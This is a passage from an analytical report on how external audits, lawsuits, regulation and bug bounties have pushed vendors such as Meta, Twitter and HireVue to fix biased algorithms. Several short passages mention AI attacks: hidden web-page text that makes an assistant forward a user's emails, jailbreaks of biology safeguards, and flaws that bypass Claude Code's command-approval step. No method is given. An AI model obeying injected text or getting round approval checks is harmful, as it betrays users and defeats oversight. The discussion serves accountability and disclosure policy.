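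This study did not prompt the legal case, which began before the paper appeared in April 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), HUD's complaint of August 2018 already covered delivery as well as targeting. HUD issued a formal charge on 28 March 2019. The study added a public measurement of the problem HUD had alleged.

Another audit tested a change Facebook made under the 2019 settlement. Facebook had a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. It modified this tool for housing, job and credit ads, as it had agreed to do, and renamed it Special Ad Audience. Sapiezynski and colleagues found that the new version still produced demographically biased audiences, as Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) recount in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*.

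### The 2022 settlement and the system Meta built

The Justice Department took over HUD's case, and in June 2022 it filed a complaint and a settlement on the same day. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads by the end of the year and to build a system to reduce the skew in delivery by sex and estimated race.

The civil penalty was only $115,054, the maximum available according to the Justice Department's summary of the case. Facebook's revenue was already $36 billion a year in 2017, or that much in less than two minutes, so the fine can't have motivated the repair. The pressure came from the unresolved lawsuit. If the two sides failed to agree on numerical targets by December 2022, the settlement would lapse and the government could resume the case. If they agreed, Meta would be free of the claims but under a court's supervision until June 2026.

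The targets rest on a measure called variance. Meta first works out who could have seen an ad, meaning users who fit the advertiser's criteria and have recently seen any ad on its platforms. It weights these users by how many ads they normally see and calculates each group's share. Then it compares those shares with the groups' shares of the times Meta actually displayed the ad:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |expected share − actual share|

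Suppose women should receive 50 percent of an ad's displays but receive 62 percent. Women are then 12 points over their share and men 12 points under, and half the 24-point total gives a variance of 12 percent. Meta would have to move that share of the displays from women to men to correct the imbalance.

Meta's Variance Reduction System adjusts who sees a housing ad by changing bids in the ad auction. Each time Meta can show a user an ad, it scores the competing ads by multiplying the advertiser's bid by the predicted chance that the user will respond, then adding a quality score. While a housing ad runs, the system repeatedly compares the sex and estimated race of the users who have seen it with those of the users eligible to see it, and raises or lowers the bid for particular users to bring the two groups closer together. Meta uses the sex that users report and estimates race from surnames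 and postal areas.

The settlement required a set percentage of Meta's housing ads, not all of them, to have a variance below 10 percent, and a set percentage to have a variance below 5 percent. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked the results every four months. The table combines its first report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), with its October 2024 report of the same name. All figures are percentages of the housing ads that Meta displayed at least 300 times.

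| Limit on variance | Target, January–April 2023 | Result | Target, May–August 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 80.6 | 87.6 | 90.2 | 93.7 |
| Sex, 5% or less | 68.5 | 78.1 | 78.3 | 86.3 |
| Race, 10% or less | 69.7 | 75.6 | 80.1 | 83.8 |
| Race, 5% or less | 48.5 | 52.1 | 56.8 | 64.0 |

Meta beat every target in both periods, and its results improved as the targets rose. Guidehouse's own calculations matched Meta's exactly, but the firm applied the agreed formula to totals Meta had supplied, so the match is weaker confirmation than it seems. Meta had also proposed and paid the firm, with the government's consent, so this was a contracted evaluation. The figures begin only after the system was running, so they cannot show how much it reduced the skew.

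### An independent test of the repair

Imana and colleagues filled that gap using ordinary advertising accounts. They wanted to run the same ad with and without the system, but Meta requires advertisers to declare housing ads, and that declaration switches the system on. So they advertised other things, including a hair product, golf and two universities, and falsely declared one copy of each ad as housing. They ran 36 such pairs, budgeting $20 per ad, on audiences drawn from North Carolina's voter list.

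In all 18 pairs that tested race, variance was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it, including 15 pairs where it fell below 5 percent. Variance by gender had less room to improve because it was already below 5 percent in 15 of 18 pairs without the system.

These figures probably make Meta look slightly better than it should. The researchers couldn't see the expected shares that Meta uses, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads with the system switched on. This almost guarantees that those ads look close to the target. The raw numbers don't have this problem. The hair-product ad, which the researchers expected to skew towards Black women, had an audience that was 60 to 65 percent Black without the system and 43 to 44 percent with it.

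The most telling result concerns job and credit ads, to which Meta had voluntarily extended the system. When the researchers declared the same hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, its audience was still 55 to 60 percent Black, and its variance stayed above 10 percent. The company, system and ad were the same, but only housing ads had a court-enforceable target. This strongly supports the view that audits need legal force, though it comes from one ad shown to three audiences.

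With the system on, ads also reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12 percent more per person reached. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it. Meta had evened out delivery partly by showing the ad to fewer people, and nothing in the settlement prevented this.

Imana and colleagues found other gaps in the settlement's terms. It counts displays rather than people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times counts as balanced. It also gives small ads the same weight as huge ones. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19 percent accounted for 79 percent of displays, so a company could meet the race target while leaving most of what users see uncorrected. The researchers have no evidence that Meta did this. But a measure's flaws matter more once it becomes a legal target, because the vendor has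 no duty to do better than it requires.

Legal force was also slow. The new system started more than three and a half years after the delivery study, whereas IBM released its improved face classifier 66 days after receiving notice of Gender Shades.

### A law that let employers decide whether it applied

New York City tried to make audits themselves compulsory. It enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring and promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law combines publicity with a legal duty, so in principle it should satisfy supporters of both.

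The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators have long treated anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law.

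In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from only 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3 percent).

The title refers to how hard those numbers are to interpret. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this narrowly, as when an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions, including human ones. A company whose recruiters read the scores alongside CVs can decide that it isn't covered, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company uses no such tool, uses one outside the law's scope, or is breaking the law.

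Employers also had good reason to interpret the definition in their own favour. Publishing an audit invites questions, and a low ratio could help a rejected applicant's lawyer, while publishing nothing carried little risk. Nearly all the audits that Wright's team found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private.

Enforcement put little pressure on companies to comply. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city department responsible for enforcing the law. The department had relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. When it checked 32 companies itself, it found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Waiting for complaints makes little sense here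 because applicants who never receive a notice don't know that software has scored them, which is the same problem Houk described in the housing case.

Even a published audit may reveal little. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool and what evidence to collect. Employers may leave out some historical data as long as they disclose the omission. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) identify further problems with how reliable the data is and which demographic groups the tests include. They work for Eticas, which has built software for complying with the law, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, though no obvious one in calling the audits weak.

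Penalty size alone doesn't explain the contrast with Meta, whose fine was trivial. The Justice Department named one company and one system, and agreed a numerical target that Meta had to meet. New York let employers judge whether they had a duty, and those that accepted it had to publish a number but not improve it. The duty also fell on the employers who used the tools rather than the vendors who could have fixed them, so vendors faced only whatever pressure their customers passed on.

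### What companies tell investors

US securities law imposes a different duty to publish, requiring listed companies to tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Companies can be liable for misleading statements. If harming the public reliably cost companies money, that risk should appear in their filings.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested this by matching reports of harm from AI systems to the filings of the companies that provided or used them. They used language models to sort both into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities, and checked the labels against a human coder's. They had filings from before and after 1,901 incidents. For half of these (950), the company disclosed the relevant type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Only 23 (about 1 percent)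 led the company to revise its warning to refer to the specific technology, product or harm.

The filings covered the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation. This pattern fits the idea that companies attend to what costs them money. However, the share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026.

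All of this measures what companies disclose, not whether they fix their products. A company can fix a product without changing its annual report, or add a warning to the report without fixing the product. Allmendinger and colleagues also did not measure the companies' costs, and they point out that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in a company as large as Alphabet.

The researchers do mention some incidents that led to action. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars after an accident in 2023. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement in Illinois. Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. The researchers attribute these changes to regulators, courts or the press, and by including the press they concede something to the publicity view.

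### Repairs without a court order

Defenders of public naming reply that no court or regulator ordered Microsoft, IBM or Megvii to change anything after Gender Shades, yet all three released products with far fewer errors on darker-skinned women. Facebook's block on racial exclusion in 2017 also came before any settlement. The housing lawsuits began with a published story. If ProPublica had reported its ad purchase only to Facebook, the fair-housing groups would not have learned how to repeat it.

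These examples show that vendors sometimes make repairs the law doesn't require, but legal pressure may still be necessary when a repair hurts the vendor's business. A face classifier that makes fewer mistakes is a better product, so Microsoft could advertise its repair. Facebook's advertisers used postal-code targeting, and evening out ad delivery made each viewer more expensive to reach. Facebook gave up postal-code targeting only to settle lawsuits, and it met a strict limit on uneven delivery only where a court could enforce it.

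## The case for private reporting: bug bounties and coordinated disclosure

People who favour private reporting accept that vendors act in their own commercial interest and want outsiders to use that motive instead of fighting it. Software companies have accepted private reports of security flaws for decades, and several of the largest AI developers now pay for some kinds of report.

### Why a vendor might fix more in private

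After a public audit, a vendor's press office may have to respond before its engineers have looked at the problem. A private report gives the engineers time to investigate first. It can include the exact inputs, times and account used, so they can find the event in their records and reproduce it, and they can ask the finder questions. With no press coverage to rebut, the company also has less reason to attack the finder's methods, as Amazon did after the second face-classification study.

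Secrecy is most useful when other people could exploit the fault. For example, if hidden text on a web page can make an AI assistant forward its user's emails to a stranger, anyone who reads a full account of the trick before the vendor fixes it can try it. By contrast, nobody could use the error rates published in Gender Shades to make the software misclassify more women, and publishing them warned customers who might otherwise have relied on it. Keeping such errors private may earn the vendor's goodwill, but it doesn't protect anyone.

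Bug bounties also pay people for work that many already do for nothing. In Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021), Rumman Chowdhury, then head of Twitter's AI ethics team, points out that companies learn about their faults from users who test products unprompted and get no reward.

### From discovery to publication

Coordinated disclosure has five stages: discovery, report, validation, repair and publication. In the email example, the finder first works out how to trigger the fault reliably and writes down the steps. She sends them privately to the vendor, with the date on which she intends to publish. The vendor's staff try the steps, judge how much damage an attacker could do and check whether anyone else has already reported the fault. Then they fix the software and, ideally, ask the finder to try again. Finally, she and the vendor publish an account so that customers know to update and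 other vendors can check their own products. The Gender Shades auditors followed part of this procedure when they gave three vendors about seven weeks' notice.

The date matters because a vendor that faces no deadline can postpone a fix indefinitely. Its customers don't know about the flaw, so they can't complain or leave. But if the finder publishes at once, attackers may learn of the flaw before a fix exists. A deadline is a compromise between these risks. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which coordinates reports of software flaws, normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor has released a fix. Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, normally allows 90 days.

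### How disclosure affected software patches

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) compares how quickly vendors released patches before and after a flaw became public, using records from CERT and SecurityFocus, a website that catalogued security flaws. Among vendors that had not yet released a patch, disclosure raised the chance of releasing one at any given moment nearly two and a half times.

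To see what this could mean in practice, suppose a vendor has a 2 percent chance each day of patching a secret flaw. Half of such flaws would have a patch after about 34 days. If disclosure raised the daily chance to 5 percent, half would have one after about two weeks. (These daily rates are invented; only the ratio comes from the study.)

Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones. Vendors were slower when the disclosure did not come from CERT, so an established intermediary may have more influence on them than a finder acting alone.

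The researchers could not choose at random which flaws to disclose. Some flaws become public because attackers are already using them, and a vendor might rush to patch those anyway. Arora and colleagues got consistent results from a second data set, which makes an error in the records less likely but doesn't solve this problem.

Even so, the result counts against letting the vendor decide when to publish. It supports a private report followed by a public one on a date set in advance. It is less clear how well this applies to AI, because a software patch usually changes identifiable lines of code, while a model's tendency to favour one group over another may have no specific location in the model.

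### Twitter's cropping algorithm

Twitter tried both public and vendor-run reporting on its photo-cropping algorithm. From 2018, the algorithm automatically cropped photographs to give previews a consistent size. A model trained on eye-tracking data scored each part of a picture by how likely it was to attract attention, and the software cropped around the highest-scoring point.

On 18 September 2020, Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted that the crop favoured his own white face over a Black colleague's. Other users spent the weekend running tests. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) describes one test that put Barack Obama and the senator Mitch McConnell in the same tall image. The crop appeared to favour McConnell whichever man was on top.

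Individual pictures like these could not show a general bias. One user tested 92 pairs of photographs of faces on a plain white background and found that the crop favoured Black people.

Twitter replied on 1 October with *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020). The company wrote that its own analyses had found no racial or gender bias, but that it should have published them when it launched the product. It promised further tests and said it would rely less on automatic cropping. The earlier analysis had used only 200 trials for each pair of groups. By a rough calculation, that gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, so Twitter could easily have missed a modest preference.

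In the new and much larger analysis, *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) placed photographs of celebrities side by side, 10,000 times for each pair of groups, and recorded which person the model scored higher. A model with no preference would pick each group half the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reported differences from parity of 8 percentage points in favour of women over men and 4 points in favour of white people over Black people. The preference for white faces was 7 points among women and 2 points among men. The researchers found little support for another complaint, that the crop focused on women's bodies. The crop missed the head in no more than 3 of 100 pictures for either gender, usually because it focused on something like the number on a sports shirt.

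The model's preference for white men over Black men reversed when the researchers scored each photograph separately instead of joining two together. Yee and her co-authors suspect that the model responds to contrast. Most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out. That would also explain why the user who tried white backgrounds got the opposite result, although the researchers call the explanation speculative.

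They recommended removing the automatic crop. Even a model that treated every group equally on average would keep users from choosing how to present themselves, and it could still crop a particular photograph in a demeaning way. In March 2021 Twitter began testing full-size previews on phones. By 19 May, when it announced the results of the analysis, all phone users could see photographs with standard proportions uncropped and check the preview before posting.

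*Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* credits this change largely to the publicity around users' tests. The sequence of events supports that. Less than two weeks after Madland's post, Twitter had publicly committed to reducing automatic cropping, and it then did so. Twitter withdrew the algorithm rather than repairing it, and the withdrawal was still incomplete in September 2021, when a spokesperson told Tech Brew that retiring the algorithm was "a work in progress" and that Twitter was still working on uncropped photographs for its website.

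### The bias bounty

The bounty came after these changes. From 30 July to 6 August 2021, Twitter let anyone with an account at HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs, examine the cropping model and submit an assessment of its harms. Twitter (2021) called the contest a "one-off challenge" and kept it separate from its existing bounty for security flaws.

Judging was harder than in a security contest. Kyra Yee, one of the organisers, explained that a security flaw either lets someone in or doesn't, while people disagree about what is harmful or fair. The organisers gave points for explaining how a bias would hurt a community, for considering more than one marginalised group, and for the number of people a fault might affect. The Algorithmic Justice League, the campaign group Buolamwini founded, objected that scoring by the number of people affected would discourage work on small groups,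 such as transgender people, who may suffer the worst harms.

Twitter received about 32 entries, most of them in the last few hours, and had less than 48 hours to grade them. HotHardware's *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases* lists prizes of $3,500, $1,000 and $500 for the top three places, and $1,000 each for the most innovative and most generalisable entries. Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, won first prize for showing that the model favoured young, slim and lighter-skinned faces. Other winners found that it rarely focused on people in wheelchairs, favoured emojis with lighter skin, and was more likely to show English text than Arabic in memes.

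These entries went well beyond Twitter's own analysis, which had compared only Black and white people and men and women. This is good evidence that a vendor can learn more by giving outsiders its code and paying them. But it does little to show that a bounty leads to repairs, because Twitter had removed the crop from most photographs on phones ten weeks before the contest opened. In May it had also promised further changes, so its later work on the website can't confidently be credited to the bounty. The contest was also public, so it reveals little about what a vendor does with a report that nobody else sees.

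It was also not a great risk for Twitter, which had already published the code, easing worries about trade secrets, and was retiring the product. The organisers still needed approval from the chief technology officer and help from the legal, security and marketing teams. A vendor with more to lose could have refused at any of these points.

Chowdhury hoped to turn the contest into a permanent program. VentureBeat reported that Twitter laid off her entire team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. Outsiders can repeat a public audit after its first authors have moved on, but a bounty needs somebody inside the company to read the reports.

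### A proposal for reporting AI flaws

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues argued that people who find flaws in general-purpose AI systems have little of the guidance that security researchers get from CERT and decades of custom. They proposed a standard form for flaw reports and common rules of conduct for researchers, to help vendors reproduce a flaw and judge its urgency. They also wanted vendors to open broad disclosure programs and promise not to sue people who test in good faith.

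Longpre's group's most distinctive idea is shared infrastructure that would pass each report on to everyone who needs it. A flaw in one company's model often exists in its rivals' models too, and many other businesses build products on the same model, so a finder who tells only one vendor may leave most of the affected companies uninformed. Sharing reports this way would give private reporting some of the reach of a published audit.

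Vendors have since adopted parts of the proposal, though possibly for other reasons. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for harms that don't count as security vulnerabilities. In bounty rules posted in May 2026, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who, in its sole judgement, follow the rules in good faith. It also says it will never try to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies, though this leaves researchers to work out who else is affected. The two companies also still set separate standards for what a report must contain. OpenAI, for example, asks that attacks that hijack an AI agent work at least half the time.

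### What AI developers pay for

These programs cover less than Longpre's group wanted. Most exclude ordinary jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent.

| Program | Pays for | Does not normally pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (October 2025) | Security and abuse flaws in AI products | Jailbreaks, alignment problems and other faults in what a model writes |
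| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Attacks that hijack AI agents, leaks of company secrets, ways around account restrictions | Jailbreaks and other breaches of content rules without a demonstrable safety impact |
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty Program (July 2026) | A single jailbreak that defeats the safeguards on a fixed biology test | Other kinds of fault |
| Anthropic's public bug bounty (rules of May 2026) | Flaws in code and infrastructure | Jailbreaks, harmful content and invented facts |

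The rewards can be substantial. Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products by October 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports a base reward of up to $20,000, with multipliers that can add another $10,000. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled the top prize in its biology program to $50,000 and made the program permanent (OpenAI, 2026). Companies offer the money where they most want help, and the biology prize shows that they will pay for a jailbreak when the possible harm is serious enough.

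Anthropic also accepts reports of jailbreaks and other safety problems by email, outside its public bounty. It has used invite-only programs for work on its safety filters. Anthropic (2025) explained that limiting the number of participants allowed it to give them timely feedback.

The programs in the table would probably pay nothing to a consumer group that found a chatbot giving Polish customers wrong refund advice, or to auditors who found that a model rated equally qualified job applicants differently by race. OpenAI may reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm, though only if they have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Bias often has no such fix. After months of work with full access to the model, Twitter's researchers recommended removing the crop instead of repairing it.

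Companies have reasons for excluding content problems from their bounties. According to SecurityWeek, Google does not consider a reward program "the right format for addressing content-related issues", though it encourages researchers to report them. Yee's difficulty judging the Twitter entries also suggests that rewards suit these problems poorly. A company that paid for every objectionable answer would have to keep settling arguments about what counts as one. But this is a reason to handle such faults through another channel, and it weakens the claim that private reporting can replace audits of bias or misinformation.

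### What the public can learn about private fixes

To judge whether bounties work, an outsider needs to know how many valid reports the vendor received, how many of the faults it fixed and how long each repair took. Google's $430,000 is a total of payments, and a company can pay for a report without fixing the fault. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* mentions repairs, including "a number of leaked secrets" that the company found and dealt with through outsiders' contributions to one of its security tools, but gives no count or dates that anyone could check.

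Private reports can prompt a company to work on a broad fix. In its May 2026 rules, Anthropic told researchers that it was working on a "more holistic fix" for a class of flaws that bypassed the step where users approve a command in Claude Code, its programming agent, so it would probably close further reports of this kind as duplicates. A company that receives many similar reports can look for their common cause, which a single published example might not reveal. But the rules set no date for the fix. They also let Anthropic choose to pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation, so a finder can be paid even if the product doesn't change.

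Confidentiality terms determine whether anyone besides the vendor can add to the public record. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but it asks them not to reveal anything, even that a flaw exists, until they have its written confirmation. It promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and to make "best efforts" to finish its investigation promptly. The policy refers researchers to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines but sets no publication deadline of its own. The lack of a deadline removes much of the pressure that was associated with faster patches in the software study.

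OpenAI's biology bounties have been stricter. Both the 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) and the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026) put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. If a participant defeated the safeguards and the company ignored the finding, the participant could not say so publicly.

The vendors' reply is persuasive about the method of attack. A working way around biological safeguards could help someone make a weapon, and a repair to one model may not protect others with the same weakness. Vetting participants and keeping their prompts secret is sensible, perhaps even after a repair. Vendors can also argue that public programs attract many poor reports. Anthropic's rules let it dismiss false or purely theoretical reports written by AI and require finders to supply a working demonstration.

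Private reporting doesn't require a company to hide how many reports it accepted, how many faults it fixed or how long it took. Tech Monitor similarly wrote that organisers of bias bounties should be open about what they can change after a contest and by when. An agreement could keep the prompts confidential indefinitely and still let the finder announce, after 90 days, whether the vendor had fixed the fault.

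## The sceptical case: cosmetic responses and resistance to auditors

Sceptics distrust vendors' public responses to audits as much as their private conduct. A vendor named in an audit can issue a statement the same day, pay for another audit and help choose what that auditor examines, or close the outside auditor's account. Each response costs less than collecting new training data and rebuilding a model. Anyone who judges audits by vendors' visible responses will therefore count many cheap ones and overestimate how many products have improved.

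Birhane and colleagues, whose review included 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, concluded that it was fairly uncommon for an audit to lead to a redesign, a recall, a new company policy or regulation. But most academic papers get far less attention than Gender Shades did, so the review is a weak test of what a well-publicised audit can do.

The definition of accountability in *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) helps explain the low rate. A company is accountable to somebody who can demand information from it, discuss the answers and penalise it if they are unsatisfactory. External auditors can test a product and publish their verdict, but they can't make the vendor answer, and they depend on customers, courts or regulators to impose a penalty.

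### HireVue's commissioned audit

HireVue, an American company, sells software that records job applicants answering set questions on video and can score them automatically. On 6 November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained about the company to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. According to the complaint, *In re HireVue*, the company had said that facial expressions determined 10 to 30 percent of an applicant's score. EPIC called the scoring secret and unproven, and accused HireVue of deceiving people by denying that it used facial recognition.

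HireVue hired ORCAA, a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to evaluate its software in April and May 2020. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, not the custom assessments that HireVue builds for individual employers. ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff, a customer and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical applicants, and reviewed documents on how the company tests its models. It concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also wrote that this was "not a comprehensive audit", that the case it had studied might not be representative, and that it had taken HireVue's word for which improvements were finished.

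HireVue announced the result on 12 January 2021 in *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021). Zuloaga called the audited assessment "representative" and left out ORCAA's warning that the audit was not comprehensive. She also quoted the main finding as "The HireVue assessments work as advertised", although ORCAA had written only "The assessments". The extra word could easily lead readers to take a finding about one product as a verdict on all of them, though the announcement did say which type of assessment ORCAA had examined.

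Alex Engler, a policy researcher, objected in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* that ORCAA had not analysed HireVue's data or directly tested its models, and that HireVue had misrepresented the work. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* reported that readers had to sign a legal agreement to see the eight-page document. HireVue said in its defence, in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), that the document was publicly available, that its press release had specified the scope, and that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use.

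An audit done under contract doesn't have to be so limited. Engler contrasts ORCAA's work with an audit of Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, by researchers at Northeastern University. They examined source code, data and seven models without telling Pymetrics in advance what they would look at. They kept the right to publish and were paid before they delivered any results.

The HireVue audit did prompt some changes. ORCAA listed 20 steps, of which HireVue had finished or begun six before the audit and completed four since. The other ten were still planned or in progress. One completed step changed how HireVue handled very short answers such as "I don't know", which minority applicants gave more often. HireVue had been sending these to human reviewers and now let the algorithm score them. This closed a gap between ethnic groups in how often their answers went to human review, but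 ORCAA did not report whether the applicants' scores became fairer.

### Why HireVue dropped facial analysis

The same announcement said HireVue was removing facial analysis from its assessments, but the audit can't have caused that decision. Maurer (2021), in *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, dates the decision to March 2020, the month before ORCAA started work. ORCAA also recorded that the phase-out began before the audit, and HireVue described the two as separate.

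HireVue's official reason was that its analysis of language had improved so much that visual data added little. Zuloaga, the company's chief data scientist, said nonverbal data usually contributed about 0.25 percent of a model's predictive power, and 4 percent for jobs with a lot of customer contact (Kahn, 2021, *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*). Kevin Parker, the chief executive, added that, given people's concerns about bias, "it wasn't worth the incremental value".

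Parker's account is more convincing, because HireVue had already resisted pressure to drop the feature. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the fairness expert on HireVue's advisory board, quit in 2019 because the company would not give up video analysis, according to an article by Engler that Low (2021) reposted. HireVue decided to drop it within about four months of EPIC's complaint. An Illinois law on AI video interviews had also taken effect that January. The most plausible cause is therefore public criticism backed by the threat of regulation, and HireVue could give way easily because the feature was worth so little to it. Facebook's block on racial exclusion followed a similar course, but the company kept postal-code targeting until it had to settle lawsuits.

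The withdrawal was also less complete than it sounded. HireVue stopped building facial analysis into new models in 2020 but removed it from existing ones only as each came up for annual review, so some applicants may still have been scored on their expressions in January 2021. EPIC (2021) objected that the company would keep analysing speech, intonation and behaviour, which it said carried similar risks.

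HireVue is only partly a case of audit-washing. It used a narrow audit to advertise its fairness in general, but it was also dropping the feature its critics had attacked most.

Commissioned audits may also make the industry look better than it is. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often loses work because companies' lawyers fear she will find a problem the company can't fix, and that it will then lose "plausible deniability". The companies that hire an auditor and publish the result are probably those that expect to do well.

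Vendors can also invoke the authority of outsiders they never hired. Raji and colleagues cite the face-recognition company Clearview AI, which claimed to be "100% accurate" across all demographic groups by the ACLU's method of testing. Much of the legal action against Clearview concerned how it had obtained its photographs of people's faces, which accuracy could not justify.

### Facebook and two browser add-ons

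Some vendors try to stop the audit instead. In 2020, researchers at New York University launched Ad Observer, a browser add-on for studying political advertising on Facebook. It sent the researchers the ads that volunteers saw, along with Facebook's explanation of why it had shown them. In early August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts and their access to the platform.

Facebook's stated reason was privacy. In *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, Clark (2021) wrote that the add-on evaded the company's detection systems and collected data about people who had not agreed to take part, including usernames and links to profiles. Facebook had warned the researchers in the summer of 2020, and in October it gave them 45 days to stop. Clark also wrote that Facebook had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order", a reference to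 a settlement over its earlier handling of users' data.

Two days after the shutdown became public, Samuel Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, rejected any suggestion that the order required the shutdown. In *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* (Levine, 2021), he told Mark Zuckerberg that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and noted that Facebook had since corrected its claim. Mozilla's *Why Facebook’s claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* disputes the privacy objection. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the add-on twice before recommending it, and found that it collected ads and targeting data but no personal posts or information about friends. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook shuts down research, blames user privacy rules*, the NYU researchers said they had taken precautions against gathering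 names and user numbers.

Mozilla's review makes privacy a poor explanation for shutting down this tool, though Facebook had reason to worry about data collection in general. A few years earlier, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained millions of users' data through an academic's app.

Facebook had offered the researchers its own data on ads from the 2020 US election, which Clark called more comprehensive. The U.S. Senate's *Letter to Facebook re NYU Ad Observatory* (2021) cites reports that this data covered only the three months before the election and left out ads seen by fewer than 100 people. Researchers who rely on such data also can't easily check what the company has omitted. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group based in Berlin, points out that almost half the British ads in Facebook's public library disappeared days before the 2019 general election.

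From March 2020, about 1,500 volunteers installed an AlgorithmWatch add-on that recorded what Instagram showed them. AlgorithmWatch found that Instagram probably encouraged people to post pictures showing their bodies in particular ways, but Facebook, Instagram's owner, denied this. In May 2021, Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that it was breaking the terms of service and European privacy law, and that the company would move to "more formal engagement" if the matter wasn't resolved. AlgorithmWatch replied that its server immediately deleted data about people who hadn't volunteered. But in July it closed the project and deleted the data it had collected, because it could not risk going to court against a company worth a trillion dollars.

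Facebook told Engadget, "We did not threaten to sue them" (*Researchers shut down Instagram study following backlash from Facebook*). The company said it had privacy concerns and wanted AlgorithmWatch to comply with its terms and continue the project. Both sides may be sincere, since a small organisation can reasonably read an ambiguous phrase as a legal threat. The project still ended, and AlgorithmWatch lost the data it would have needed to check later whether Instagram had changed.

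### X goes to court

In July 2023, X (formerly Twitter) sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that had published research on hate speech and disinformation on the platform. Kolodny reports in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out* that X accused the group of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers. X also claimed that CCDH had broken its terms of service by scraping, or collecting posts with automated software.

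A federal judge in California dismissed the suit on 25 March 2024 and wrote that the "case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech". Civil-liberties groups had argued in a brief, described in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*, that companies should not be able to use contract claims to recover money for reputational damage. X appealed. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*, one appeal judge questioned X's claim for damages, and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information.

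Winning in one court doesn't end the risk. X also sued Media Matters, another watchdog, for defamation in Ireland, and a judge in California ordered X to stop pursuing the case. Varona (2025), in *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*, reports that an appeal court lifted that order in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to object.

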